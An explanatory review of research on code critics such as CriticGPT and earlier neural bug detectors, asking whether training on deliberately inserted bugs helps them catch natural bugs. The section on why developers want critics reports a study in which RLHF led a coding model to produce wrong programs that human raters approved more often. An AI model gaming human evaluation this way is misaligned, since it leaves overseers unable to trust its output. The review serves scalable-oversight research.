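# Whether code critics trained on human-inserted bugs catch naturally occurring bugs

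## Inserted bugs, natural bugs and what would count as transfer

A code critic is a language model that reads a programming task and a program written for it, then writes a critique listing what is wrong with the program. To train one, developers need many programs with known bugs, and the easiest way to get them is to pay people to put bugs into code on purpose. These are called inserted bugs, while a natural bug is one that the writer of the code, human or model, made while trying to get the code right. Developers care about natural bugs, so it matters whether a critic trained on inserted bugs finds them too.

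The main evidence comes from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which describes CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI built on GPT-4 and trained mostly on programs with inserted bugs. The training helped with natural bugs, where human raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of comparisons. But people had already found the natural bugs in that test, and the training left CriticGPT inclined to overlook kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

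An example from the paper shows a critic at work. The task asks for a Python function that opens a file but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT wrote a function that works out the file's full path and checks whether it starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT quoted that line and commented that the check is insecure, because an attacker could use a symbolic link or a directory with a similar name. (A file in "/safedir_old" would get through.)

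That is a natural bug, since ChatGPT was trying to write a safe function. If a contractor had taken a correct version and swapped in the weaker check, the same line would be an inserted bug. The distinction is where the bug came from, which a reader often can't tell from the line itself. The mix of bugs also differs, because people who plant bugs choose some kinds more often, and others less often, than a model produces them by accident.

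### Why developers want critics

Chat models get much of their behaviour from human ratings, through a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set it out in three steps:

1. Contractors write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 in that project), and a language model trains on imitating them.
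2. Contractors rank several model outputs for the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. A second model, the reward model, trains on predicting which output people will prefer.
3. The language model answers a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its scores go up. This step uses no human labels.

The reward model therefore learns the raters' mistakes from step 2, and step 3 trains the language model towards whatever the raters wrongly liked.

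Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this on programs. They trained a small coding model on competition-style problems, each with about 34 unit tests, to pass the two simplest tests for each problem. Passing these two tests stood in for a human rating, because raters in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. This measure correlated with human verdicts almost as well as the raters' verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 against 0.63).

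Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after the training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run the code. Nobody had inserted bugs, and the full set of tests determined which programs were wrong. The students approved 29.6% of the wrong programs written before training and 47.9% of those written after, although the model had barely improved at solving the problems. Its wrong programs had become harder to read, and they could now pass every test a student wrote.

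According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), ChatGPT's mistakes get subtler as the model gets more accurate, so raters have more trouble spotting them. A critic is supposed to help because checking a reported bug takes much less work than finding it. Jan Leike, a co-author of the CriticGPT paper, made this argument in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023): if somebody points to a line and gives an input on which it fails, the rater only has to confirm the failure.

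### The earlier critics of summaries

CriticGPT's direct predecessor critiqued prose. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked contractors to criticise model-written summaries of stories and articles, and trained a model to write similar critiques. The flaws in those summaries occurred naturally. In the main experiment, people listed every fault they could find in a summary, either alone or with eight model-written critiques. They found something to criticise in 54% of the model-written summaries when working alone and in 78% when they had the critiques.

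This isn't obviously progress, because there is no list of a summary's real flaws to check complaints against, and someone who sees eight confident complaints may accept a few bad ones. So Saunders and colleagues also had contractors write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record what it was. Readers with the model's help found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without it.

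Assisted readers caught more flaws, while the share of their criticisms that were valid barely changed. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted readers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted readers'. More than a quarter of the criticisms in both groups were wrong or worthless.

Saunders and colleagues used planted flaws to test the critic. They did not compare critics trained with and without such flaws, so their results can't settle whether training on planted flaws helps a critic find natural ones. That question arises with CriticGPT, whose training data included planted flaws.

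### Why anyone plants bugs, and what can go wrong

Leike argues that a good test of a critic would use real tasks that are hard enough that people need help with them. The test would also need known answers, which are difficult to get when people can't judge the tasks reliably. He proposes taking a real answer, damaging it on purpose, and seeing whether an evaluator finds the damage. Nobody has to know how good the original was. In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), he said that the altered version is most likely worse than the original, which is enough for a label.

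Inserted bugs also help with training, because a rater who has just inserted a bug can easily see which critiques mention it. McAleese and colleagues point out that a rater who compares critiques of ordinary model-written code may be unable to verify an obscure complaint, and may not notice a serious bug that every critique missed. Much of that code also has no serious bug, so there is little to learn from it.

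At Leike's 2023 talk, an audience member suggested that a detector might learn to notice that someone had altered the text, whether or not the change did any harm. Leike agreed that the flaws should look natural and that removing signs of alteration could be difficult, but he left open how much those signs would matter in practice. In 2024 he still called natural-looking flaws hard to make. He also warned that CriticGPT's good scores on held-out inserted bugs were to be expected, because it had been trained on the same kind of data.

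Some inserted bugs come with obvious clues. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) lists examples from DebugBench, a collection of programs into which GPT-4 had inserted bugs. One program sets a variable to the text "bug introduction", and another contains the comment "Here is the bug". A critic could do well on these without understanding any code. Paid contractors are unlikely to leave such obvious clues, but the problem can also be less visible. *RXSynth* (2026), which concerns artificial training data for Java bugs, argues that a program with a genuine defect can still be a poor training example if the code around the defect doesn't resemble real code. It cites earlier work in which a smaller set of artificial examples, chosen for their closeness to real bugs, worked better than a larger unfiltered set. In another setting, training on the full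 artificial set made performance worse.

Wen and colleagues found a similar gap with a different kind of detector, a probe that reads a model's internal activations. Earlier researchers had used such a probe on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, and it picked out the flawed ones almost perfectly, scoring 99.3% where guessing scores 50%. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the wrong programs that resulted from Wen and colleagues' ordinary training. A probe isn't a critic, and this one wasn't trained on inserted bugs, but finding planted flaws is evidently weak evidence that a detector will find flaws nobody planted.

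### Counting catches and false alarms

Three numbers measure a critic's performance. Recall is the share of existing bugs it reports. Precision is the share of its reports that are real bugs. The false-positive rate is the share of correct programs it flags as faulty.

Suppose that out of 100 programs, 20 have one bug each and 80 are correct. For simplicity, assume that a critic either passes a program or reports one bug in it, and that any bug it reports in a buggy program is the right one.

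| | Selective critic | Critic that flags everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buggy programs flagged | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Correct programs flagged | 8 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Recall | 14/20 = 70% | 20/20 = 100% |
| Precision | 14/22 = 64% | 20/100 = 20% |
| False-positive rate | 8/80 = 10% | 80/80 = 100% |

A critic that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless. Real systems can also flag too much. The AI reviewers of hardware designs in *RTLReviewBench* (2026) rarely miss a bug, but they reject about a fifth of the correct designs.

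Precision also depends on how many of the programs are buggy. If the selective critic reviews 50 buggy programs and 50 correct ones at the same rates, it catches 35 bugs and raises 5 false alarms. Its precision is now 88%, though the critic hasn't changed. The false-positive rate doesn't depend on this mix, but computing it requires some correct programs. Both of CriticGPT's main test sets consist of programs with known bugs, so they can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate. McAleese and colleagues instead asked raters whether a critique contained a hallucinated bug, meaning a reported problem that the code doesn't have. This is a sensible substitute because a critique usually makes several comments, and only some of them may be correct.

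The terms vary across the literature. Wen and colleagues use "false positive rate" to mean the share of wrong programs that people approve. Those approvals are missed bugs in the table's terms.

### Three claims that need different comparisons

"The critic works on natural bugs" can mean at least three things, and people often present evidence for one as evidence for another.

Transfer can mean simply that the critic finds natural bugs. Showing this requires only one critic, a set of natural bugs identified without its help, and a count of its false alarms. Identifying the bugs is the difficult part. A natural bug gets into a test set because a person noticed it, a test failed or a developer later fixed it, and each of these routes misses some bugs. CriticGPT's natural bugs were ones that an earlier rater had pointed out, and McAleese and colleagues say that such bugs are typically easier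 for people to spot. The set excludes bugs that every rater overlooked, which are the ones a developer would most want a critic to catch.

Transfer can also mean that the critic finds natural bugs better than the same model did before the training. Measuring this requires a baseline, because a strong model can find many bugs with only a suitable prompt. A fair comparison uses the same starting model and the same programs, with and without the critic training, and counts false alarms as well as catches. Otherwise a critic could seem better only because its critiques are longer. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a bug, and that models which hallucinated more bugs also tended to catch more real ones.

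The strongest reading of the gain is transfer, meaning that training on inserted bugs made the model better at catching natural ones. A clean before-and-after result doesn't establish transfer, because the training also gave the model practice at writing critiques and many human ratings of them. Establishing it would require comparing two critics on the same natural bugs. Both would have the same starting model, amount of training and kind of raters, but only one would train on inserted bugs.

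Ideally there would be a third critic, trained on natural bugs that come with written descriptions. Inserting a bug produces both a faulty program and a description of the bug, and the benefit of training on inserted bugs might come mostly from the description. McAleese and colleagues came nearest to testing transfer when they trained critics on unmodified code alone, but they scored those critics with GPT-4 instead of human raters.

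Many studies that compare inserted bugs with natural ones make none of these training comparisons. They give both kinds to the same reviewers and count the misses, which measures how hard each kind is to detect. This helps in deciding whether a benchmark of inserted bugs is too easy, but it is weak evidence about transfer, because easy bugs might still teach a critic habits that help it find harder ones. The difficulty comparison can also mislead. When someone at the 2023 talk asked whether the planted flaws in the summaries were less subtle than the model's own, Leike answered that the comparison was confounded, because people may plant flaws that aren't actually hard to find.

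## Earlier bug detectors trained on machine-made bugs

Researchers trained bug detectors on inserted bugs for years before CriticGPT. A detector checks a single function for a bug and, if it finds one, marks the faulty variable or symbol and picks a replacement. Unlike a critic, it writes no explanation and has no description of what the function should do. A script, rather than a person, inserted the bugs by taking correct code from public repositories and making one small random change. Software engineers call the result a mutant.

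Some early reports were optimistic. *DeepBugs* (2018) concluded that seeding bugs through simple code changes gave accurate detectors that also worked on real-world bugs. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, put later detectors through a stricter test and got a much worse result. They studied three types of bug:

- Wrong variable: the code uses one variable where it should use another.
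- Wrong operator: the code has, say, `<` where it needs `<=`.
- Swapped arguments: the code passes the right values to a function in the wrong order.

He and colleagues give an example of a wrong-variable bug from imgaug, an open-source image library. A function there takes a horizontal shift, `x_px`, and a vertical one, `y_px`, and is meant to compare each with a small threshold, once from below and once from above. Both comparisons for the horizontal shift use the right variable, but the pair for the vertical shift reads:

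```
y_px < 1e-4 or x_px > 1e-4
```

The second comparison should use `y_px`. The programmer presumably copied the horizontal pair and forgot to change one name.

### Near-perfect on inserted bugs, 3% precision in practice

He and colleagues started from CuBERT, a language model with 340 million parameters that had already learned from source code. They trained it to detect wrong-variable bugs on a balanced set of functions, half of them correct and half with an inserted bug. Then they tested it three times:

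1. The first test had 336 correct functions and 336 with inserted bugs. The detector was close to perfect.
2. They replaced the inserted bugs with 336 natural ones. Precision fell by 7 percentage points and recall by 56.
3. They kept the natural bugs and raised the number of correct functions to 61,539. Precision was now 3%.

To find natural bugs, He and colleagues searched the histories of open-source Python projects for edits that fixed one of the three types of bug, such as an edit that replaced one variable with another. The natural bugs are therefore ones that a developer noticed and fixed. The "correct" functions are those without such a fix, so a few may contain bugs that nobody has found.

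The tests separate two causes of the failure. Only the bugs changed between the first and second tests, and the detector missed far more of the natural ones. With the same correct functions, it raised the same number of false alarms, but precision dropped slightly because it caught fewer bugs. The third test used the same bugs as the second, so recall stayed the same. But it had many more correct functions for the detector to flag by mistake, so precision collapsed.

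A detector called BugLab did just as badly on real code. Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021), in *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*, trained two models together: one inserted bugs and the other tried to find them, and the first learned to choose bugs that the second would miss. They ran the finished detector on popular Python packages and checked 1,000 of its warnings by hand. Only 19 pointed to real bugs, a precision of about 2%. (They call this a false-positive rate of about 98%, meaning the share of warnings that were wrong.)

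Some of those false alarms probably came from the training data. Python's `find` returns -1 when it can't find a piece of text, and never returns anything lower. Changing `== -1` to `<= -1` therefore makes no difference, but the training procedure counted such a change as a bug. The detector then flagged correct code that used `<= -1`.

### How rare bugs lower precision

Suppose a detector catches half of all buggy programs and flags 1% of correct ones. If there is one buggy program for every 2,000 correct ones, it raises 40 false alarms for each bug it catches, so its precision is 1/41, or about 2.4%. The table shows the same detector's results on 100 buggy programs mixed with different numbers of correct ones.

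| Correct programs per buggy one | Bugs caught | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 98% |
| 4 | 50 | 4 | 93% |
| 183 | 50 | 183 | 21% |
| 2,000 | 50 | 2,000 | 2.4% |

He and colleagues put the ratio of correct to buggy functions in practice at about 2,000 to one, but the source they cite counted bugs per line. *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (Karampatsis and Sutton, 2019) found one simple bug per 1,600 to 2,500 lines of Java. Most functions have several lines, so this would make buggy functions more common than one in 2,000. But the study counted bugs that developers had fixed over a project's whole history and divided by its final size, and only some of those bugs would have been present at any one time, so the true ratio is unclear. He and colleagues' own test set had 183 correct functions for each wrong-variable bug, so a detector that flagged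 roughly 5% of the correct functions produced mostly false alarms.

### Training on inserted bugs first and natural bugs second

He and colleagues' remedy has two phases:

1. The detector trains on about 150,000 correct functions and the same number with an inserted bug. This teaches it roughly what such bugs look like.
2. It then trains on a few hundred natural bugs among a very large number of correct functions. For wrong variables there were 626 bugs and 118,888 correct functions.

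They also changed the model's design and its training objective, for example by giving little weight to correct functions the model already recognised. The test functions came from different projects than the training functions. To see what each phase contributed, they trained other versions that skipped a phase, merged the two, or used inserted bugs in both. Each cell gives precision, then recall, on natural bugs.

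| Training | Wrong variable | Wrong operator | Swapped arguments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inserted bugs only (phase 1) | 3%, 35% | 10%, 49% | 1%, 40% |
| Natural bugs only (phase 2) | flagged no bugs | 48%, 26% | flagged no bugs |
| Both sets merged into one phase | 6%, 24% | 13%, 42% | 2%, 33% |
| Two phases, inserted bugs in both | 36%, 6% | 27%, 6% | 44%, 8% |
| Inserted bugs, then natural bugs | 65%, 14% | 52%, 44% | 74%, 6% |

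The full method made the detector much more selective. For wrong variables, the percentages imply that the version trained only on inserted bugs caught 119 of the 336 natural bugs and raised about 3,350 false alarms, while the full method caught 46 and raised 25 false alarms. The second detector raises few enough false alarms for a developer to use, but it misses about six of every seven bugs.

Part of this gain could come from stricter flagging alone, because any detector raises fewer false alarms if it flags only the functions it rates most likely to be buggy. To check, He and colleagues varied the confidence threshold for flagging a function and averaged the detector's precision over the resulting levels of recall. On this measure, the detector trained with the full method scored three to four times as high as one trained only on inserted bugs for wrong variables and wrong operators. It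 had no clear advantage for swapped arguments, so the second phase may have done little there beyond making the detector flag fewer functions.

The version with inserted bugs in both phases is the most informative comparison. Its second phase had as many bugs as the full method's, among as many correct functions, and only the origin of the bugs differed. It caught 21 wrong-variable bugs with 38 false alarms, against 46 and 25 for the full method. Natural bugs evidently taught the detector something that inserted ones didn't. (Swapped arguments are again an exception: the version with only inserted bugs caught 19 to the full method's 14, though with 24 false alarms instead of 5.)

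But the inserted bugs helped too. Without them, the detector found no natural bugs of two types and substantially fewer of the third. This is evidence of transfer in the strong sense, since training on inserted bugs improved performance on natural ones. The extra training in the first phase may explain some of the gain, because no version of the detector spent that training on something else. Still, inserted bugs worked well as preparation, even though the 3% figure shows they worked badly as the only training.

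He and colleagues also ran the full method on the current code of over a thousand projects and inspected 100 warnings for each type of bug. Two of them judged every warning independently, then settled their disagreements. For wrong variables, 50 warnings were bugs, 10 were code quality issues such as unused variables, and 40 were false alarms. For swapped arguments, 17 were bugs and 80 were false alarms. Nobody knows how many bugs the projects contained, so recall is unknown.

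Of the 100 wrong-operator warnings that He and colleagues inspected, only 6 were bugs and 80 were quality issues, mostly code that compares a value with `None` using `==` instead of the recommended `is`. Developers often tidy up such comparisons, and the training set, which was drawn from project histories, included those edits as bug fixes. When He and colleagues filtered these warnings out and inspected another 100, they found 37 bugs.

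### More natural bugs, or more realistic inserted ones

With only a few hundred natural bugs, He and colleagues couldn't tell whether having more would make inserted bugs unnecessary. For *Can we learn from developer mistakes?* (2022), Richter and Heike Wehrheim collected about 33,000 natural bugs, again from fixes in public Python projects. They trained versions of one detector, tested them on 2,028 natural bugs from a collection that BugLab's developers had filtered by hand, and measured false alarms on ordinary functions from GitHub.

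| Training | Natural bugs located | Correct functions flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mutants only | 31% | 33% |
| Natural bugs only | 16% | 19% |
| Mutants, then natural bugs | 44% | 30% |
| Mutants, then mutants made in code that once had a natural bug | 33% | 28% |

Even 33,000 natural bugs were a poor substitute for a very large number of mutants, perhaps because the detector memorised the smaller set. The best results again came from training on mutants first and natural bugs second. As a control, shown in the last row, Richter inserted artificial bugs into functions that developers had repaired, so that only the surrounding code was realistic. This barely helped, which suggests that the natural bugs themselves caused most of the improvement.

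After training on natural bugs, the detector located 76% of mutants, down from 84%. Richter attributes the drop to the detector forgetting some patterns that had helped only with mutants. This fits the worry that a model trained on inserted bugs partly learns to recognise signs of insertion.

All four versions flagged far too many correct functions to be usable. They had trained on equal numbers of buggy and correct functions, whereas He and colleagues' second phase used mostly correct ones. When He and colleagues reduced the correct functions in that phase to one per bug, their averaged precision score for wrong variables fell from 21 to 7. So training on natural bugs improves what a detector finds, but the detector also needs to train on a lot of correct code to avoid false alarms. Richter, Haltermann and colleagues compared two detectors with developers in *Are Neural Bug Detectors Comparable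 to Software Developers on Variable Misuse Bugs?* and found that one of the detectors raised more false alarms than the developers did.

In *How to Train Your Neural Bug Detector*, Richter and Wehrheim (2023) made a broader comparison using various mixtures of natural and artificial bugs. The best setting improved existing detectors by up to 170% on simple Python bugs, and they expected further gains from more data of either kind.

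The alternative is to insert more realistic bugs. *Semantic bug seeding* (2021) describes SemSeed, a tool Patra and Pradel built that takes a bug a developer once fixed and recreates a similar one in other code, using names that fit the new location. For example, in a loop that runs up to `coordinates.length`, SemSeed replaced that limit with `coordinates.offsetHeight`, which also refers to a dimension. The older random method replaced it with `coordinates.enableClickBuster`, which a developer would be unlikely to write by mistake.

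Patra and Pradel trained one version of the DeepBugs detector on random inserted bugs and another on SemSeed's, then tested both on 412 natural JavaScript bugs they had gathered from developers' fixes and an existing collection. At one typical setting, the SemSeed version caught 53% of the natural bugs, compared with 7% for the random version, with roughly the same precision. It was also trained on fewer inserted bugs, about half a million compared with 3.7 million. Only the inserted bugs differed between the two versions, so this is good evidence that transfer to natural bugs depends heavily on how the inserted bugs are made.

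Other attempts to make machine-made bugs more realistic also improved detectors, though the gains vary. *DeepMutants* (2021) reports a 5.82% gain on real-world bugs from mutations that account for the surrounding code. It also reports that each detector did best on the kind of mutant it had trained on. In *Learning Realistic Mutations*, Richter and Wehrheim (2022) used a language model to generate mutants. These resembled real bugs more closely than the mutants software testers use, and training on them produced better detectors.

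Bugs can be hard to find without being realistic. BugLab's inserting model learned to produce difficult bugs, and training on them raised the share of natural bugs that the detector located from 27% to 31%. But the mix of inserted bugs differed from that of natural ones. Swapped arguments made up 24% of inserted bugs and only 12% of natural bugs, while wrong comparison operators made up 7% of inserted bugs and 17% of natural bugs. *The Power of Types* raises a related concern that including bugs an ordinary type checker would catch in training sets can bias a detector towards the wrong kind of bug.

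The largest measured effect of natural errors comes from an easier problem. In *Break-It-Fix-It*, Yasunaga and Liang (2021) trained a model to repair Python code that wouldn't parse. The parser identifies every such error, so the task doesn't test detection or false alarms. A model trained on random corruptions repaired 62.0% of about 15,000 snippets containing errors made by people, and more training of the same kind raised this only to 63.3%.

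Yasunaga and Liang then let the model attempt other naturally broken snippets and kept the repairs that parsed. A second model learned from these pairs to break correct code the way people do, and the first model trained on both the natural and the imitated errors. After two rounds it repaired 90.5%. A version trained only on the imitated errors still repaired 84.6%. Training on inserted errors alone can therefore achieve most of this repair rate if the model that inserts them has learned from natural ones.

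### What carries over to critics

The best-supported lesson from these detectors is about testing. A detector could score nearly perfectly on held-out inserted bugs and still miss more than half of the natural ones. Even a good score on natural bugs meant little unless the test also included enough correct programs. Both points apply to any system that reports bugs, in whatever form.

The advice to finish training on natural bugs probably applies to critics too, but it is uncertain how much those bugs would add. CriticGPT's training data also mixed the two kinds, though most of the bugs were inserted. CuBERT couldn't find most of these bugs until it was trained on thousands of inserted ones. A large language model can often find bugs from a prompt alone, so a critic depends less on its specialized training. Unrealistic inserted bugs may therefore harm it less, and realistic ones may improve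 it less.

Critics can also compare the program with the task, whereas a detector has to infer a function's purpose from names and coding habits. The inserted bugs differ too, since a contractor trying to hide a mistake can make it much subtler than a random change of variable and can spread it over several lines.

The rarity of bugs is less of a problem for a critic that reviews code fresh from a model, because such code fails far more often than code that developers have already tested and published. If one program in five is faulty, the detector in the earlier table has a precision of 93%. But that detector raises at most one alarm per program, while a critic can make several comments, any of which may be wrong. Some of BugLab's false alarms took its developers a couple of minutes to dismiss, even though each consisted of only a marked symbol and a suggested replacement. A written explanation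 could make a false alarm quicker to check or more convincing.

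## How CriticGPT was trained on tampered programs

The earlier detectors had mostly relied on scripts to insert bugs. For CriticGPT, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into Python programs that ChatGPT had written, a procedure that McAleese and colleagues call tampering. Each contractor then rated critiques of the program they had tampered with, and CriticGPT learned from those ratings.

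The programs came from the questions and answers that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues selected answers in which at least half the lines were Python and kept only the largest block of code from each. The programs were short, typically a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), and the critic never had to look through several files, which limited its later use. When OpenAI announced CriticGPT, it was starting to bring similar models into its rating process. But *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later OpenAI code reviewer, says that CriticGPT shaped the reviewer's methods but was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment.

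### Inserting and describing a bug

McAleese and colleagues illustrate tampering with a request for a Python function that makes a list of `n` lists. ChatGPT's answer was correct:

```
return [[] for _ in range(n)]
```

The contractor changed it to:

```
return [[]] * n
```

If `n` is 3, both versions return `[[], [], []]`, so a quick look at the output doesn't reveal the bug. But the tampered version puts the same list in all three places. Appending 5 to the first list gives `[[5], [], []]` in the original and `[[5], [5], [5]]` in the tampered version. Python programmers often make this mistake, and a script that swaps operators or variable names would be unlikely to produce it.

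The contractor then described the bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code. In the example, they quoted the faulty expression and explained that it creates several references to one list, so editing any element changes them all. Contractors who inserted more than one bug described each one.

### Checking that a critic could miss it

Contractors also had access to a critic, and OpenAI asked them to confirm that it missed each inserted bug in at least one of three critiques. In the example, the critic commented only that the function's name wasn't very descriptive, so the contractor could submit the bug. If the critic had found it, the contractor would have tried a bug that was harder to find.

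This rule is fairly lenient. If a critic finds a certain bug with probability *p* in each review, and the three attempts are independent, it finds the bug all three times with probability *p*³. The bug therefore passes the check with probability 1 − *p*³.

| Chance that one critique finds the bug | Chance that the bug passes the check |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 88% |
| 80% | 49% |
| 90% | 27% |
| 99% | 3% |

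The check removes bugs that the critic almost always finds, but lets through many that it usually finds. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce the rule either. Even so, McAleese and colleagues report that collecting bugs this way made them noticeably subtler, and harder for both the research team and the critics to find. OpenAI updated the contractors' critic twice during the project. Contractors checked much of the data against ChatGPT and much against an early version of CriticGPT.

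In his 2023 talk, Leike suggested something similar: having people plant flaws, then discarding any that other people found. He also wanted the flaws to resemble natural ones. Checking that a bug is hard to find does not ensure this, because a hard-to-find bug can still be one that ChatGPT would rarely make. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted bugs differ considerably from ChatGPT's natural errors. They suggest training a model to do the tampering, which they expect would produce bugs closer to ChatGPT's own.

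Later work shows that having a model insert the bugs doesn't guarantee that they are realistic. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026), Choi, Kaya and colleagues trained one small model in two roles. As the generator, it edited a correct program so that it still ran but failed at least one test. As the fixer, it tried to repair the result. The generator earned a reward when the fixer succeeded in some but not all of four attempts, which pushed it towards bugs that were difficult but fixable. The reward did not require the bugs to be realistic.

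The training improved repair of bugs that language models had made, but performance on bugs inserted by human annotators eventually got worse. The annotators had deliberately broken correct programs. The model-made bugs occurred naturally when two language models tried to solve the tasks, and the researchers kept the programs that ran but failed a test.

Choi and colleagues then added a pool of 900 reference bugs, both natural and inserted. They rewarded the generator for making similar edits and also trained the fixer on the reference bugs. Compared with the original method, this doubled the repair rate on natural bugs, a gain of 11 percentage points, and raised the rate on the human bugs by 3.4 points. The experiment tests the effect of training only on repair, and every test program had a bug, so the fixer could not raise a false alarm. Still, the result suggests that difficulty alone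 is a poor guide when choosing bugs for training.

*SPC* (2025) applies a similar check to step-by-step reasoning. A "sneaky generator" writes faulty steps, and a step counts as a success only if the critic misses it and it lowers the chance of solving the problem. The second condition filters out changes that look wrong but do no harm. Like OpenAI's check, these conditions don't ensure that a model would make the error naturally.

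Another worry was that a critic might learn to recognise tampering instead of finding bugs. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish tampered from untampered code and found that small ones did this poorly, but accuracy rose smoothly with model size. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time, so they can't have relied entirely on the signs that classifier used.

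### Ranking critiques of the tampered program

After submitting a bug, the contractor compared four critiques of the tampered program. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth, which McAleese and colleagues call the gold critique, consisted of the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor answered these questions about each critique on a scale from 1 to 7:

- Did it point out the inserted bug? (This is critique-bug inclusion, and contractors rated it separately for each bug.)
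- Did it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Did it contain at least one nitpick?
- Did it contain at least one fake problem, meaning a hallucinated bug?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, relative to the other three?

OpenAI told contractors to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise, to mark down nitpicks, and required them to explain their ratings in writing. More experienced reviewers rechecked a random sample of tasks, including 14% of the median contractor's.

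Contractors didn't know which model had written a critique, but they could recognise their own. They typically rated it higher than independent raters did, though they sometimes admitted that a model's critique was more helpful or more complete. Their own critiques were much shorter, averaging 126 tokens compared with 310 for the models' critiques of tampered code, so the inflated ratings may have taught CriticGPT some preference for short critiques that focus on one bug.

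### Why ordinary ChatGPT answers weren't enough

A rater who knows about an inserted bug can mark down a well-written critique that misses it and credit a clumsy one that finds it. McAleese and colleagues point out that style affects which critique people prefer, so a critic can win comparisons without finding more bugs. If OpenAI had asked people to compare critiques of unaltered ChatGPT answers, raters would also have struggled to verify obscure complaints and notice missed bugs, and many of the answers would have had no serious bug.

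An existing collection of bugs could also supply known answers, but tampering left the rest of the program as ChatGPT wrote it, so the code was more like what the critic would eventually review.

McAleese and colleagues support this reasoning with measurements of how much raters agreed. For critiques of programs with inserted bugs, they calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Raters agreed significantly more on whether a critique had caught the named bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks or hallucinated bugs.

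The researchers also checked how often two raters preferred the same critique in a pair. Raters often disagreed, especially about critiques of poorly rated ChatGPT code for which nobody had described a bug. They agreed significantly more often on tampered programs, where they had a description of the inserted bug.

In that second comparison, the tampered programs differ from the ordinary ones both in their bugs and in having a description. The description may matter more. McAleese and colleagues found that, in general, raters agreed more when they had a reference description, and people can also write one for a natural bug once they have found it.

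Raters can also agree more often without their ratings being more accurate in every respect. Suppose ChatGPT's original program had a serious bug that the contractor never noticed, and one critique finds that bug while another finds the inserted one. Raters who know only about the inserted bug are likely to agree that the second critique is better, although the first may be just as useful. They can count the natural bug when they answer the question about missed problems, but only if they recognise that it's real.

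### From rankings to a trained critic

OpenAI used the rankings much as it used rankings of ordinary answers when training ChatGPT. It trained a reward model to predict how highly people would rank a critique overall, so the scores depended on the other qualities raters cared about as well as on whether the critique mentioned the inserted bug.

OpenAI then trained the critic with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that makes high-scoring outputs more likely while limiting how much the model changes in each update. The critic critiqued programs from the reward model's dataset, and the reward model scored the critiques.

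CriticGPT, the versions of ChatGPT in the study, and their reward models all started from the same GPT-4 checkpoint, a saved state of the model. CriticGPT's fine-tuning used less compute than ChatGPT's. During PPO, every prompt given to CriticGPT asked for a critique.

### How much of the data was tampered

McAleese and colleagues say that the large majority of their training data came from tampering, with some unmodified code included. Their statistics on the length of the data suggest a more even mix. They list the total number of tokens and the average length of each kind of text, and dividing one by the other gives these approximate counts:

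| | Tampered | Unmodified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT answers | 7,300 | 5,700 |
| Critiques written by models | 21,900 | 23,100 |
| Contractors' critiques | 7,300 | none |

The counts fit the procedure, in which each tampered program gets three model-written critiques and one gold critique, and each unmodified program gets four model-written critiques. But only about 56% of the answers in these counts are tampered, which is hard to call a large majority. Perhaps the statistics include unmodified data that the final training used less or left out.

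Some of the answers CriticGPT saw in training, both tampered and unmodified, presumably contained bugs that ChatGPT had made by accident. Nobody had described these bugs for the raters, so a critique that found one was less certain to get credit than a critique that found an inserted bug.

The reward model's training data included all of the critique comparisons, plus as many ordinary ChatGPT comparisons as the compute budget allowed. People had made the ChatGPT comparisons to train a general assistant. These could have taught the reward model something about what makes an answer good, including when code is right, but it's unclear how much this helped it judge critiques. McAleese and colleagues chose the mixture that worked best on CriticGPT's validation set.

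CriticGPT was therefore trained on a mixture in which inserted bugs played the largest part. If it does better than ChatGPT on natural bugs, the unmodified code or the ChatGPT comparisons could be partly responsible.

### Searching for a longer critique

The trained critic wrote more concise critiques than ChatGPT. This leaves fewer complaints for a person to check, but a critic that makes fewer comments also has fewer chances to mention the bug. McAleese and colleagues addressed this with a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search, which runs when the critic reviews a program and doesn't change the critic itself.

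The procedure relies on the format of a critique, in which each comment follows a quotation from the program, called a highlight. Every highlight begins with a fixed marker. If the software adds this marker to an unfinished critique, the critic has to quote another part of the program and comment on it.

1. The software starts a critique with the opening marker, and the critic completes it in four different ways.
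2. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the software keeps the best two.
3. The software removes the signal that ended each of these critiques, along with the last paragraph if it contains no highlight. It then adds the opening marker again, and the critic writes four continuations of each critique, which makes eight new ones.
4. The software again keeps the best two and extends them, until there have been four rounds in all.
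5. It compares the critiques from every round and picks the one with the highest value of:

```
reward model score + length modifier × number of highlights
```

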